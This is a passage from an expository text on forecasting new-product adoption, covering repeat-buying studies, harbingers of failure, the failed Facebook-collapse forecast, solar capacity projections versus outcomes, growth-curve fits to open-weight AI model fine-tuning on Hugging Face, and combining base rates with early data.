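Loyalty to a successful new brand can form quickly, although marketers used to assume it grew slowly. Ehrenberg and Goodhardt examined 23 successful launches, mostly of groceries. In 22 of them, people who bought the new brand did so about as often as buyers of established brands from the first full quarter, an average of 1.8 times a quarter against 1.9.

The antidepressant Prozac shows the pattern. The share of doctors prescribing it rose from 3% in its first full quarter to 21% six quarters later. Prescribing doctors wrote an average of 2.3 new prescriptions each in both quarters.

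Successful brands differ in their number of buyers, but their purchase frequency is nearly the same. A forecaster can therefore learn little from purchase frequency about how large a successful brand will become. Ehrenberg and Goodhardt describe a mobile grocery shop that manufacturers used to test new products on a panel of shoppers. The tests predicted repeat buying accurately but could not predict how many people would buy the product in real shops.

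A lasting brand can also have a low repeat-buying rate at first. On average, only 24% of the new brands' buyers in one quarter bought again in the next, compared with about 50% for established brands. Ehrenberg and Goodhardt suspect that many people tried the new brands once out of curiosity. A forecaster who compared a lasting new brand with an established one on this measure would mistake the new brand for a fad.

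*New Brand Extensions*, by Singh, Scriven and colleagues, compared successful and failed launches of brand extensions, which are new products sold under an existing brand name. Successful extensions soon reached penetration and repeat-purchase levels close to those of established extensions, while repeat purchases of the failing ones declined from the third quarter after launch. A company may therefore need at least six months of data to see the difference.

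### Harbingers of failure

Even repeat purchases can be a sign that a product will fail, depending on who makes them. *Harbingers of Failure* (Anderson, Lin and colleagues, 2015) identified customers of an American convenience store chain who tended to buy new products that the chain later dropped. A new product was more likely to fail if these customers bought it.

The data covered more than ten million purchases by 127,925 loyalty-card holders between November 2003 and November 2005. These customers bought 8,809 new products, of which 40% were still on sale three years after their introduction. Anderson and colleagues counted the rest as failures. They used products launched before July 2004 to sort customers by the share of the new products they bought that had failed. They then tested whether each group's purchases in a product's first 15 weeks predicted its survival, using 2,953 later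 products.

| Customers' earlier new purchases that failed | Change in survival chance per extra early purchase (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Up to 25% | +1.1 |
| 25–50% | +0.2 |
| 50–67% | −0.7 |
| Over 67% | −2.6 |
| Too few purchases to classify | +1.1 |

The figures for the two middle groups could be due to chance, but the one for the last group almost certainly isn't. When all customers were treated alike, each extra sale raised the chance of survival by just 0.1 points. If total sales stayed the same but the share from the two groups with the worst records rose from 25% to 50%, the predicted chance of survival fell by about 31%. When Anderson and colleagues identified harbingers by the failed products these customers had bought at least three times, the drop was 56%.

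The likely explanation is that customers with the worst records have unusual tastes, so most other people may not like what they like. They also bought 12% more of the chain's least popular existing products than customers with the best records did. Unlike imitation in the Bass model, this explanation doesn't require customers to influence each other. In the same data, purchases by customers with good records were a positive sign, so there may also be harbingers of success.

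Separating early sales by customer group improves forecasts modestly. Anderson and colleagues held back 1,213 products for an out-of-sample test. Predicting that every product would fail was right 54.1% of the time, and using total early sales raised this only to 55.0%. Separating the customer groups raised it to 61.4%, or about 78 more correct predictions than using total early sales.

Ordinary facts about a product improved predictions more than separating the customers did. Anderson and colleagues also measured how often each model gave a randomly chosen survivor a higher chance of survival than a randomly chosen failure. A model using only total sales did so 60% of the time, and separating the customers raised this to 62%. Adding price, repeat purchases, whether the product was a store brand and similar facts to total sales raised it from 60% to 71%, and separating the customers then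 added only one more point. With these facts included, the harbinger effect remained but shrank from 2.6 to 1.7 points per purchase.

The chain also couldn't have made these forecasts at the time, because sorting customers by failed purchases required knowing which products would survive three years, and the later products came out within two years of the earlier ones. Anderson and colleagues note that a company with longer records wouldn't have this problem. They also found that customers who bought very unpopular existing products were about as useful a signal as those who bought failed ones, which partly avoids the problem.

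### Do harbingers appear elsewhere?

Simester and Tucker, two members of the original team, extended the finding with Yang in *The Surprising Breadth of Harbingers of Failure* (2019). They found whole zip codes where the adoption of a new product was a sign that it would fail. Households there also bought less popular products at a second retailer and gave money to congressional candidates who were less likely to win. House prices in these zip codes rose more slowly than in neighboring ones. After following households that moved, the researchers concluded that people with such tastes tend to choose the same places to live, rather than pick up their neighbors' tastes.

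This makes it less likely that the effect was a quirk of one chain's data. But a separate team, Rossetti, Milli and colleagues (2017), got weaker results when it used early adopters to make forecasts. *Forecasting success via early adoptions analysis* studied new products at Italy's largest retailer and new artists on the music site Last.fm. The team looked for people who tended to adopt hits early and people who tended to adopt flops, and used both groups to predict whether later items would keep attracting more adopters. It waited four weeks before making a prediction about a supermarket product and two months for an artist.

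When the new method predicted a hit, it was right 78% of the time for products and 77% for artists, but most of the items were hits. A rival method that predicted only flops was right for 29% of products and 35% of artists, so the other 71% and 65% must have been hits. Calling everything a hit would therefore have been right more often than the new method, whose published error rates imply an overall accuracy of about 57% for products and 59% for artists. Its predictions of flops were right only 32% of the time for products and 47% for artists.

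Still, flops were somewhat more common among the items it called flops than among all items, and its predictions of hits were much less accurate when adopters were randomly shuffled among items. Who adopts early matters in both studies, but neither supports withdrawing a product on that evidence alone.

### Takeoff, dip and chasm

A slow start can be as misleading as a fast one. Many household durables sell poorly for years and then take off, meaning sales suddenly jump and keep growing. Golder and Tellis, who proposed the affordability model mentioned earlier, established takeoff as a research topic. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a summary of marketing research, puts the usual wait at 6 to 10 years and identifies falling prices as the main trigger. Color television, for example, took off about nine years after launch.

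According to the same summary, sales grow for another 8 to 10 years and then drop by 15 to 32% in a slowdown. Products that take off fastest also tend to decline fastest. One explanation is that people who buy mainly because others are buying also stop when others stop.

A dip in total sales doesn't necessarily mean fewer people are adopting. First purchases of color televisions, for instance, held up during the 1970 dip.

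In *Crossing the Chasm* (1991), the best-known account of an early dip, Geoffrey Moore argued that the first buyers of a new technology are enthusiasts and visionaries, while mainstream buyers avoid risk and want something different. A product can therefore sell well to the first group and then stall.

Van den Bulte and Joshi modeled the idea mathematically in 2007. As Anderson and colleagues describe it, the model has a group of influential buyers and a group of imitators, and sales can dip between the two, depending on how strongly the first group influences the second. Suppose, for example, that enthusiasts buy 20,000, 50,000, 80,000, 50,000 and 20,000 units in the first five years, and imitators buy 10,000, 30,000, 70,000 and 120,000 in their first four.

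| Year | Total sales if imitators start in year 2 | Total sales if imitators start in year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| 4 | 120,000 | 60,000 |
| 5 | 140,000 | 50,000 |
| 6 | – | 70,000 |
| 7 | – | 120,000 |

The buyers are the same in both cases, but a two-year delay turns steady growth into a peak followed by a dip. A forecaster who fitted a single S-curve in year five would probably conclude that the market was nearly saturated, as Bass's regression indicated for color television in 1958.

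This shows that a chasm is possible, but not that it is common or that it explains the dips in real sales. Price changes, recessions and limited supply can also cause such dips. Moore's claim also covers products that never recover, and when a product disappears, there is no second rise in sales to show that a mainstream market existed. Anderson and colleagues add that the theory concerns disruptive technologies and is less relevant to groceries, where enthusiasts play a smaller part.

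### The forecast that Facebook would collapse

In January 2014, two engineering researchers at Princeton University forecast that Facebook would soon lose most of its users. Cannarella and Spechler (2014), in *Epidemiological modeling of online social network dynamics*, treated joining a social network as an infection and leaving it as a recovery. In the standard epidemic model, people recover at a constant rate whatever others do. Cannarella and Spechler assumed instead that people leave because others have left. With S for people who might join, I for current users, R for people who have left or refuse to join, and N for everyone, their equations are

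dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − νIR/N

dR/dt = νIR/N

β sets how fast users recruit new ones, and ν how fast people who have left draw others away. The last equation is always positive as long as there are any users and at least one person who refuses to join. R therefore keeps growing, and every network must eventually empty. Cannarella and Spechler say so themselves.

They had no data on active users, so they used the number of Google searches for each network's name. They argued that searches measure activity better than registered accounts do, since people who never log in don't search. For MySpace, which had already risen and fallen, the searches matched the known history well. Facebook also passed MySpace in searches in April 2008, when it reportedly passed MySpace in web traffic. The new model's squared errors on the MySpace data were about 75% lower than the standard epidemic model's.

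Searches for Facebook jumped by about 20% in a week in October 2012. Cannarella and Spechler attributed this to a change at Google and multiplied all later figures by 0.804. The adjusted series peaked in 2012 and declined through 2013. The model fitted to this series predicted that Facebook would shrink to 20% of its peak by about the end of 2014. Fits that were up to 15% worse gave dates from July 2014 to February 2016, and the paper's conclusion gives a range of 2015 to 2017.

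Facebook's data scientists replied within days with a parody. They applied similar methods to declining online interest in Princeton and forecast that the university would have no students by 2021. Facebook kept growing, and reported 1.23 billion monthly users at the end of 2013, 1.39 billion a year later and 2.13 billion at the end of 2017. An 80% loss from the 2013 figure would have left fewer than 250 million.

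The forecast's first error was to infer the number of users from searches. Searches fell while the number of active users grew, probably in part because people were switching to phone apps and no longer needed to search for the site. Nobody could have seen this problem in the earlier match with MySpace, because most people then reached social networks through a web browser.

The model then projected a collapse from a mild decline. Once nearly everyone has joined, the equations reduce to a declining logistic curve. At the fitted ν of 0.0498 a week, membership falls from 80% to 20% of the population in 56 weeks. The model cannot represent a network that loses a few users and then levels off.

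The year of decline was also a poor guide to how fast the collapse would be. The fit depended on how many people had refused to join at the start, which nobody had measured. That number was about 2,350 per billion people in the best fit, 1 in the fit with the earliest collapse and 410,000 in the one with the latest. Cannarella and Spechler recognized part of the problem. They noted that a slower decline than their best forecast was more likely than a faster one, and that without the data from after 2012 the model could fit Facebook staying the same size indefinitely.

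Cooney, Prieto-Castrillo and Bar-Yam (2016), in *Analysis of Infectious-Recovery Epidemic Models for Membership Dynamics of Online Social Networks*, later confirmed that networks in the model always die out. They built an extension with the same exponential growth phase in which any proportion of people can remain members in the long run. Early growth therefore can't show whether a network will last, because both models fit it equally well but can predict different outcomes.

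The model was fitted to the whole of MySpace's rise and fall, so its good fit did not test whether it could forecast. A fairer test would have been to fit the model to data up to a year after MySpace's peak and predict the rest. Even that would have covered only one network, chosen because it had failed.

### Survivorship

Most adoption research has survivorship bias. Researchers study products that lasted, because failures disappear before anyone has collected much data on them. A model fitted to such data can describe how successful products grow but not how likely a new one is to succeed.

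Suppose 20 of 100 new products last. Sixteen of those 20 started fast, and so did 24 of the 80 that failed. Of the 40 products that started fast, 16 lasted, so a product that starts fast has a 40% chance of lasting. That is double the average, but failure is still more likely. Someone who studies only the products that lasted may overestimate how well a fast start predicts success, because they see that 80% of those products started fast but don't see the 24 fast starters that failed.

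Several of the findings above have this limitation. Ehrenberg and Goodhardt left out failed brands because data on them were sparse, so their study can't show whether buyers of a brand that later fails also settle into normal habits at once. Rossetti and colleagues described the trajectories of hits and flops using only items that people had kept adopting for at least half of the study period, which excluded the shortest fads. The usual wait of 6 to 10 years for takeoff is based on products that did take off. A product that has sold poorly for eight years may be about to take off, as color television was, or may never take off, and we can't infer from the average wait which is more likely.

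Even the data on harbingers, which include failures, leave out the earliest ones. Every product had already passed the chain's market tests, and the main analysis excluded those withdrawn within 15 weeks, although including them did not change the pattern. Anderson and colleagues expect that the success rate would be considerably lower than 40% if they could count every product that manufacturers had proposed. They cite other estimates for packaged goods that range from 10% to 47%. A forecaster who assumes a rate near the top of that range when the true rate is near the bottom will be too optimistic, however well the early sales fit a curve. A later section explains how to build base rates into a forecast.

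## How well have growth curves forecast new technologies, including AI models?

Growth forecasts are easy to check in energy because agencies publish projections every year and later count what the world built. Solar power has an especially long record of forecasts. Most forecasters expected its growth to slow long before it did, but projections of steady exponential growth were too high.

### Solar power against the official forecasts

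By the end of 2025 the world had about 2,974 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels, including 698 GW installed that year, according to IEA-PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (2026). The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) gives 2,397 GW in *Renewable energy highlights* (2026). Part of the gap comes from whether capacity is measured in the direct current that panels produce or the alternating current that the grid uses. Developers often install more panels than the equipment that converts the current can handle at once. Jäger-Waldau's *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (2025) notes that the panels can have up to twice the capacity of the grid connection. The comparisons below use the higher count unless they mention IRENA.

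The best-known forecasts come from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Its *World Energy Outlook 2010* projected that solar capacity would grow from 15 GW in 2008 to 110 GW in 2020 and 197 GW in 2025. Actual capacity in 2025 was 15 times the projection. Capacity grew by an average of more than 36% a year from 2008, compared with the projected 16%. According to pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*, the world reached 180 GW, the outlook's projection for 2024, in January 2015.

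Those figures are from the outlook's central scenario, in which governments kept their existing policies and cautiously carried out the new ones they had announced. The IEA also modeled policies strong enough to give a 50% chance of limiting global warming to 2°C. That scenario had 748 GW of solar panels in 2035, slightly more than the world installed in 2025 alone.

Later outlooks started from higher totals but had similar errors. The 2012 edition projected just over 600 GW for 2035, as pv magazine's *IEA renewables to rival coal by 2035* reported at the time. In 2018 the IEA expected yearly installations to fall steadily to 90 GW by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). Installations in 2025 were nearly eight times that level. Even the IEA's 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions had installations peaking at 657 GW a year in 2040. Installations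 passed that peak in 2025 by IEA-PVPS's count, but not by IRENA's.

In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey describes the pattern behind these misses. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest data, then projected that yearly installations would stay near that level. Suppose a market of 100 GW a year grows by 30% annually. A flat forecast would give 500 GW over the next five years, but actual installations would total 1,176 GW.

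The IEA's scenarios describe what would happen under stated policies, and governments later adopted stronger ones. Jäger-Waldau recommends treating the scenarios as a conservative benchmark rather than a prediction. That is a fair defense of any one outlook, but it is less convincing when the same error recurs for many years. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, energy researchers at LUT University in Finland, reviewed every outlook from 1993 to 2022 and report in pv magazine that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those for solar power were far too low.

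Organizations that wanted solar power to succeed also underestimated it. *Solar Generation* (2008), by the industry association EPIA and Greenpeace, lists the forecasts from its earlier editions. The forecast for installations in 2010 rose from 2.8 GW in the 2001 edition to 7.0 GW in the 2008 edition. The world installed an average of about 17 GW a year from 2009 to 2011. So the IEA's caution about policy can't fully explain why forecasts were too low.

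Creutzig (2017), in *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, argues that energy models poorly represented the feedback between sales and prices. Subsidies in places such as Germany and California increased sales, the price of solar modules fell by about 23% each time total capacity doubled, and lower prices brought in more buyers. From 2008 to 2025, capacity doubled between seven and eight times, which at that rate would cut the price by about 86%. Creutzig adds that the models underestimated the cost of competing technologies.

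Forecasts for the next year have been much more accurate. For 2024, Jäger-Waldau reports a conservative market forecast of 495 GW, an optimistic one of 628 GW and an outcome of 597 GW. The highest forecasts for 2025 were around 700 GW, almost exactly what IEA-PVPS later counted, although other forecasters expected the market to shrink.

### S-curves and steady growth

To test roughly whether a simple curve would have done better than the IEA's models, we can use three counts taken about three years apart: 15 GW at the end of 2008, 67 GW at the end of 2011 and 180 GW in January 2015. The table extends different curves from these counts to the end of 2025. The power law is N = a × (t − t₀)^b, where t₀ is the year from which time is measured. Its growth never stops, but the percentage growth rate falls every year.

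| Curve | Counts used | Forecast for end of 2025 (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | all three | 287 |
| Power law, clock starting at end of 2000 | last two | 1,900 |
| Power law, clock starting at end of 1990 | last two | 2,900 |
| Exponential | last two | 6,700 |
| Actual total | – | 2,974 |

The logistic forecast is too low by a factor of ten, and the exponential forecast is too high by a factor of 2.3. Growth had slowed from 65% a year in the first three years to 39% in the next three. Growth on a logistic curve slows as it nears a ceiling, so this slowdown implies a ceiling of 287 GW. The exponential curve keeps growth at 39% a year indefinitely. One of the power laws is almost exactly right, but a forecaster in 2015 would have had no good reason to measure time from 1990 rather than 2000.

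In *Limits to growth in the renewable energy sector* (2017), Hansen, Narbel and Aksnes fitted a logistic curve to the world's wind and solar capacity up to 2015. They had found that the same kind of curve described the history of nuclear and hydroelectric power. They argued that wind and solar growth was already slowing as a logistic curve predicts, and that future capacity would fall well short of IRENA's plans.

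Rypdal (2017) replied that the data could not show whether growth was logistic or exponential, for much the same reason that early sales can't show where a product's sales will level off. In *Empirical growth models for the renewable energy sector* (2018), Rypdal added the power law as a third possibility, since growth can slow without approaching a fixed limit.

Later data support Rypdal's caution. On a logistic curve with a fixed ceiling, the percentage growth of the total falls every year. But yearly solar installations rose by 93% in 2023, according to IEA-PVPS, so the total grew by a larger percentage than in 2022. Creutzig's feedback may explain this. As solar spreads, panels get cheaper and become worth installing in more places, which raises the ceiling. Griliches similarly expected better hybrids to raise the ceiling for corn.

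Forecasts that assume steady exponential growth err in the other direction, by being too high. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) extended solar power's past growth and found that it would supply 20% of the world's energy in 2027. The paper presented this as an extrapolation to show that solar power could matter soon, and warned about the method's limits. Lopez and colleagues note that the 15.5 terawatts (TW) of solar capacity in one IEA scenario for 2050 would meet 18% of primary energy demand. At that ratio, a 20% share needs roughly 17 TW, so the world would have to install about 14 TW in 2026 and 2027 combined, some 20 times the amount installed in 2025.

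Forecasters now disagree about whether solar power has reached its peak rate of growth. Yearly installations rose 93% in 2023, about 30% in 2024 and 16% in 2025. The trade association SolarPower Europe counted 664 GW of installations in 2025 and expects 612 GW in 2026, or 724 GW in its high scenario, according to TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installs Hit 664 GW In 2025; 8% Drop Ahead*.

If solar capacity followed a logistic curve and annual additions peaked in 2025, total capacity would level off at twice the current total, or about 6 TW. SolarPower Europe's medium scenario exceeds that by 2030, reaching 6.6 TW, although this is lower than its previous forecast, according to PV Tech's *World adds 664GW solar PV capacity*. So SolarPower Europe expects the fall in additions in 2026 to be temporary.

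In October 2025, the IEA forecast about 3.6 TW of new solar capacity between 2025 and 2030, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). If that covers six calendar years, it averages 600 GW a year, close to what the IEA expected for 2025. That resembles the flat pattern Koomey criticized, but this time the industry also expects little growth in the short run. By contrast, Lopez and colleagues expect annual additions to reach 1 TW between 2025 and 2030, and possibly 3 TW during the 2030s.

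### When does growth level off in a single country?

A global total adds up countries at different stages, so it can keep accelerating after growth has leveled off in many of them. Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021) therefore fitted growth curves to each country separately in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*. They looked for countries that had passed the initial acceleration and reached a stable growth rate. To compare large and small countries fairly, they measured that rate as a share of each country's total electricity supply.

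The Breakthrough Institute's *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?* assumes that growth in each country follows an S-curve. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where the curve is steepest. This maximum rate is easier to estimate than the ceiling, because a country reaches it long before its market is full.

| | Onshore wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Typical maximum national growth (% of electricity supply per year) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
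| Range for the middle half of countries | 0.6–1.1 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Global growth exceeded in half of 1.5°C scenarios | 1.3 (all wind) | 1.4 |
| Global growth exceeded in a quarter of 1.5°C scenarios | – | 3.3 |

The last two rows cover scenarios in which the world limits global warming to 1.5°C. In half of them, global solar power grows more than twice as fast as it typically did in a single country at its fastest. Countries that started later moved through the early stages faster but did not reach higher maximum rates. Cherp and colleagues therefore doubted that the world could easily match the scenarios. In the Chalmers University press release *Expansion of wind and solar power too slow to stop climate change*, Cherp suggested there may be natural limits to the speed of expansion and urged more study of other climate solutions.

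Lowe and Drummond (2021), in *Solar, wind and logistic substitution in global energy supply to 2050*, reached a more optimistic view from global data. They called the sustained growth and cost reductions of wind and solar power apparently unprecedented, and they expected high growth rates to continue because both now compete with fossil fuels on cost in many countries. Their argument is compatible with the national measurements, but it leaves open whether growth rates recorded when panels were expensive are still a limit once panels are cheap.

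The 2025 figures support the optimists' view so far. If the 698 GW of new panels produce the equivalent of 1,000 hours of full output a year, they will generate about 700 terawatt-hours, or roughly 2% of the world's electricity. That is above the scenarios' median of 1.4%. But it is a single year's figure, while Cherp and colleagues estimated rates from fitted curves. It also depends heavily on China, which has about half of the world's solar capacity and might start adding panels more slowly.

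The national rates were a poor guide, perhaps partly because of how countries were selected. Only countries whose growth had already stabilized had a maximum rate to measure, so the estimates leave out those that were still accelerating and might reach higher rates, a form of right-censoring. A plateau can also be temporary, and a curve with one inflection point can't represent a country that accelerates twice. Germany's yearly solar installations fell by more than three-quarters between 2012 and 2015, then passed their old record in 2023.

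### A solar technology that fell short

Solar panels are a famous case because they did very well, so they can't show how often early growth disappoints. The 2010 outlook is useful here because it covered several young technologies at once. The table compares its projections for 2025, in GW, with capacity recorded mainly by IRENA.

| Technology | Capacity in 2008 | IEA projection for 2025 | Recorded in 2025 | Recorded ÷ projected |
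|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 15 | 197 | about 2,390 | 12 |
| Wind | 120 | 703 | 1,291 | 1.8 |
| Biomass and waste | 52 | 134 | 155 | 1.2 |
| Geothermal | 11 | 27 | 16 | 0.6 |
| Concentrating solar | 1 | 30 | under 10 | under 0.35 |
| Wave and tidal | under 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | about 0.25 |

Concentrating solar power uses mirrors to focus sunlight, producing heat that drives a turbine. The world had about 1 GW of capacity in 2008, and the IEA expected it to reach 10 GW by 2015, which would have required growth of about 39% a year. In 2025, capacity was still below 10 GW.

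The IEA expected concentrating solar power to grow faster than solar panels through 2035, by 19.3% a year against 13.0%. Its errors in forecasting the two technologies are probably connected. As panels became much cheaper, they won customers who might otherwise have built plants with mirrors. Panels also suit small projects, from a single roof upward, so manufacturers can produce them in huge numbers and learn from each batch, while a concentrating plant is a large construction project. Jäger-Waldau reports that investors put $514 billion into solar panels in 2024 and $7 billion into concentrating solar power.

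A growth curve fitted to one technology doesn't account for its rivals. The early record of concentrating solar power gave no sign that the price of solar panels, a competitor, was about to collapse. The early record of solar panels also gave little idea how far their price would fall.

### The aging-curve model and open AI models

Competition is even faster among AI models, which companies often replace within months. Some companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Other developers can fine-tune these models (train them further for a particular purpose) and share the results on the website Hugging Face. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, treated each fine-tuned version as a citation to the original model. They fitted the aging-curve formula used for citations to the number of fine-tuned versions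 each month.

The comparison between fine-tuning a model and citing a paper is plausible, because developers hear about a model partly because others have built on it, and interest fades as better models appear. But a researcher can cite dozens of papers at once, while a fine-tuned version usually has one base model. One developer can also upload hundreds of versions automatically.

A few models account for most fine-tuning and downloads. Only 52 of the 4,121 base models (1.26%) account for 80% of all fine-tuned versions, and 249 of 714,018 models account for 80% of downloads. A forecast that works for most models could therefore still be wrong about most of this activity.

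Wang and colleagues set the head start, m, to 30 for papers, but Bhandari and colleagues set it to 1. They reasoned that fine-tuning has no equivalent of a paper's reference list, and that m = 1 lets the formula describe the number of versions directly. But this choice makes cumulative advantage much stronger, because the first fine-tuned version doubles the rate at which new ones arrive. It also means the fitness values aren't comparable with those for papers.

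With m = 1, the lifetime total is e^λ − 1, which makes the published parameters easy to check. These are some of the results for the 50 models with the most fine-tuned versions:

| Base model | λ | μ | σ | Implied lifetime total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| facebook/opt-125m | 9.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 10,000 |
| Qwen/Qwen1.5-0.5B | 21.2 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 1.7 billion |
| openai/whisper-large-v2 | 68.7 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 7 × 10²⁹ |
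| BAAI/EVA | 454,254 | 95.9 | 23.0 | a number with about 197,000 digits |
| meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | none (fit failed) |

Ten of the 50 models have a fitness above 30,000. The fit failed for another ten, which all have the same three parameter values, probably the fitting program's starting values. Companies released these ten between July and September 2024, so they were among the newest models in the data. The method therefore failed on recent models with short records, for which an early forecast would be most useful.

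Many of the remaining fits also look doubtful. For 27 models, μ is practically zero, meaning each lost half its novelty after exactly one month. So many identical values suggest that the fitting program had a lower limit of zero for μ and stopped there. The values for Qwen1.5-0.5B also give impossible counts if time is in months, as the paper specifies. They imply about 41,000 fine-tuned versions after one month and 6.4 million after a year, which is nine times the number of models in the study's download data.

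Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge the extreme values, attribute them to sudden jumps and unusual growth, and suggest that the method may need additional constraints. The critique of the original aging-curve model reported the same problem in 2014, and the prior that Shen and colleagues added to prevent it might have helped here too. Bhandari and colleagues also interpret high values of μ to mean an early surge in adoption, but in the formula a high μ means that the response comes late.

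They conclude that the curve fits most models reasonably well. But most models have a fitness of about 1 or less, which corresponds to a lifetime total of fewer than two fine-tuned versions. A good fit to so few versions is little evidence that the curve works for models that attract thousands. They also find that models of similar fitness from different companies tend to converge over time, but this finding covers only models with a fitness between 1 and 10, a range that includes just two of the top 50.

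The counts of fine-tuned versions may also be too low or too high. Bhandari and colleagues identified these versions from tags and names, and warn that they may have missed some. Short names such as "EVA", "AIM" and "DREAM", all in the top 50, could also match unrelated models.

Bhandari and colleagues report no systematic out-of-sample test, though many of the base models had been available for long enough to run one (over a year). They could have fitted their curve to the first three months, forecast the twelfth, and compared the errors with those of a simple multiplier like the one Szabo and Huberman used for videos.

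### The DeepSeek-R1 forecast

The study makes one forecast with a date. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model DeepSeek-R1 on January 20, 2025, and it quickly became popular. From 20 days of data, Bhandari and colleagues predicted that it would reach 1.3 billion cumulative downloads within 75 days of its release, or by about April 5, 2025.

That would require an average of 17 million downloads a day. The full model is about 700 gigabytes, so 1.3 billion complete copies would total nearly a trillion gigabytes. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files rather than complete copies, and automated systems can request the same files repeatedly, so a very high count is conceivable. But the forecast is not a credible estimate of how many times people would obtain the model.

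Hugging Face displays downloads over the past 30 days on a model's page and keeps a separate all-time total. The forecast should be checked against the all-time total. Because that total can't fall, a value below 1.3 billion on any date after the deadline would mean the forecast was wrong. The 30-day figure can fall as interest fades, so a low value today would not show that downloads were low in April 2025. The paper gives no later count of either kind.

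The same distinction might help explain why the forecast was so high. Bhandari and colleagues write that they recorded each model's total downloads every day from September 2024, but they don't specify which counter they used. If they added up daily readings of the 30-day figure, they would have counted each download up to 30 times.

Bhandari and colleagues had better data for DeepSeek-R1 than for most other models, because their records began before its release. For older models, the download records start partway through the trajectory, and the researchers report that the formula did not fit these models well. Even for DeepSeek-R1, the 20 days covered only the initial surge of publicity and contained almost no information about how quickly interest would fade, which the formula needs to forecast the total.

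## How can an early forecast be improved?

Forecasters can often improve an early forecast by using the histories of earlier items. For example, a forecaster predicting how quickly interest in DeepSeek-R1 would fade could have looked at what had happened to older AI models. Forecasters have to decide which histories to use and how much weight to give them.

### Combining a base rate with early data

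Suppose similar items ended with 100 adopters on average (the base rate), but a new item's early trajectory points to 10,000. These figures are 2 and 4 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Each has a standard error of 0.8 on that scale, so either could easily be off by a factor of six. The base rate's error reflects how much the final totals of similar items vary.

If the two errors are independent and follow a bell curve on this scale, the best combined estimate weights each figure by the inverse of its squared error. With b for the base rate, e for the early forecast, and s_b and s_e for their errors,

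combined estimate = (b/s_b² + e/s_e²) / (1/s_b² + 1/s_e²)

combined error = 1 / √(1/s_b² + 1/s_e²)

The errors are equal here, so the combined estimate is 3, or 1,000 adopters, with an error of 0.8/√2 = 0.57. An 80% interval extends 1.28 times that error, or 0.725, to either side, which gives a range of about 190 to 5,300 adopters. Statisticians call this method shrinkage because it pulls extreme forecasts towards the average.

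As data arrive, the error of the early forecast falls but the variation among similar items stays the same, so the item's own record gets more weight. The table assumes that the forecast from the trajectory stays at 10,000.

| Error of the early forecast | Weight on the early forecast | Combined estimate | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 20% | 250 | 30–2,100 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 1,000 | 190–5,300 |
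| 0.4 | 80% | 4,000 | 1,400–11,000 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 7,600 | 4,300–14,000 |

The combined estimate depends heavily on which similar items are chosen. If the average of 100 leaves out failures and the true average is 10, the combined estimate in the second row falls from 1,000 to about 320. A forecaster who picks only items that also started fast counts the fast start twice, because it raises both the base rate and the early forecast. With errors of 0.8, two sound estimates would differ by a factor of 100 or more only about one time in 13, so a gap that large is a warning that one of them may be unsound.

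Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, tested this kind of combination on 32 consumer durables. They fitted the Bass model to the first four, six or eight years of sales and forecast how widely people would own each product one to three years later. Their best base rate used incubation time, the number of years between a product's invention and its first substantial sales, which was 23 for the dishwasher and zero for the electric knife. Products with a longer incubation time usually took longer to reach peak sales, with a correlation of 0.68, or 0.54 without the dishwasher, which took 49 years to peak.

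| Information used | Average error |
|---|---|
| Early sales | 34.3% |
| Product category and launch year | 37.8% |
| Category, launch year and early sales | 33.1% |
| Base rate with incubation time | 31.5% |
| Base rate with incubation time, and early sales | 26.1% |

Kohli and colleagues tested forecasts that combined early sales with a base rate for each of 32 products. A base rate calculated from category and launch year barely helped, but one that included incubation time cut the error by about a quarter. All 32 products were successes, so the test doesn't cover launches that might fail. Kohli and colleagues also don't say whether they left each product out when calculating its own base rate. If they didn't, the base rates could look more accurate than they would be for a new product.

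### Hierarchical Bayes

A base rate is also an estimate, since it comes from a limited number of earlier items. If the average of 100 came from only four items, with a spread of 0.8 between items, that average has an error of 0.4. The total error of the base rate then rises from 0.8 to √(0.8² + 0.4²) = 0.89. This raises the weight on the early forecast from 50% to 56%, and the combined estimate from 1,000 to about 1,300.

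Hierarchical Bayes methods make this adjustment for every parameter of a model at once. Lenk and Rao applied them to the Bass model in *New Models from Old*, using sales of dissimilar products. One level of their method describes how the parameters vary between products, and a second describes how uncertain the forecaster is about that variation. Before launch, the forecast is based only on the earlier products. Each new sales figure then moves the estimates towards values that fit the new product's own record.

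Until a product's sales growth slows, a Bass curve fitted to that product alone can produce almost any ceiling. Including data from earlier products gives a usable forecast long before then. But during that early period the estimated ceiling comes mostly from the earlier products, so the forecast will be too low for a product that reaches a much larger market than they did.

### Forecasting by analogy

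Many forecasters use the simpler method of borrowing p and q from a similar product. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products*, tested this method on American consumer electronics. They used 23 products launched before 1995, such as fax machines and camcorders, to forecast the yearly sales of 21 later ones, such as digital cameras and smartphones. They rated similarity on 13 attributes, including price, portability and whether people used the product for entertainment. The table gives the average miss as a percentage of a product's average yearly sales.

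| Source of p and q | Average error |
|---|---|
| The new product's own sales, in hindsight | 13.7% |
| The best single analogy, chosen in hindsight | 30.1% |
| Average of all 23 analogies | 53.3% |
| Average of the five most similar | 53.4% |
| Regression on product attributes | 53.8% |
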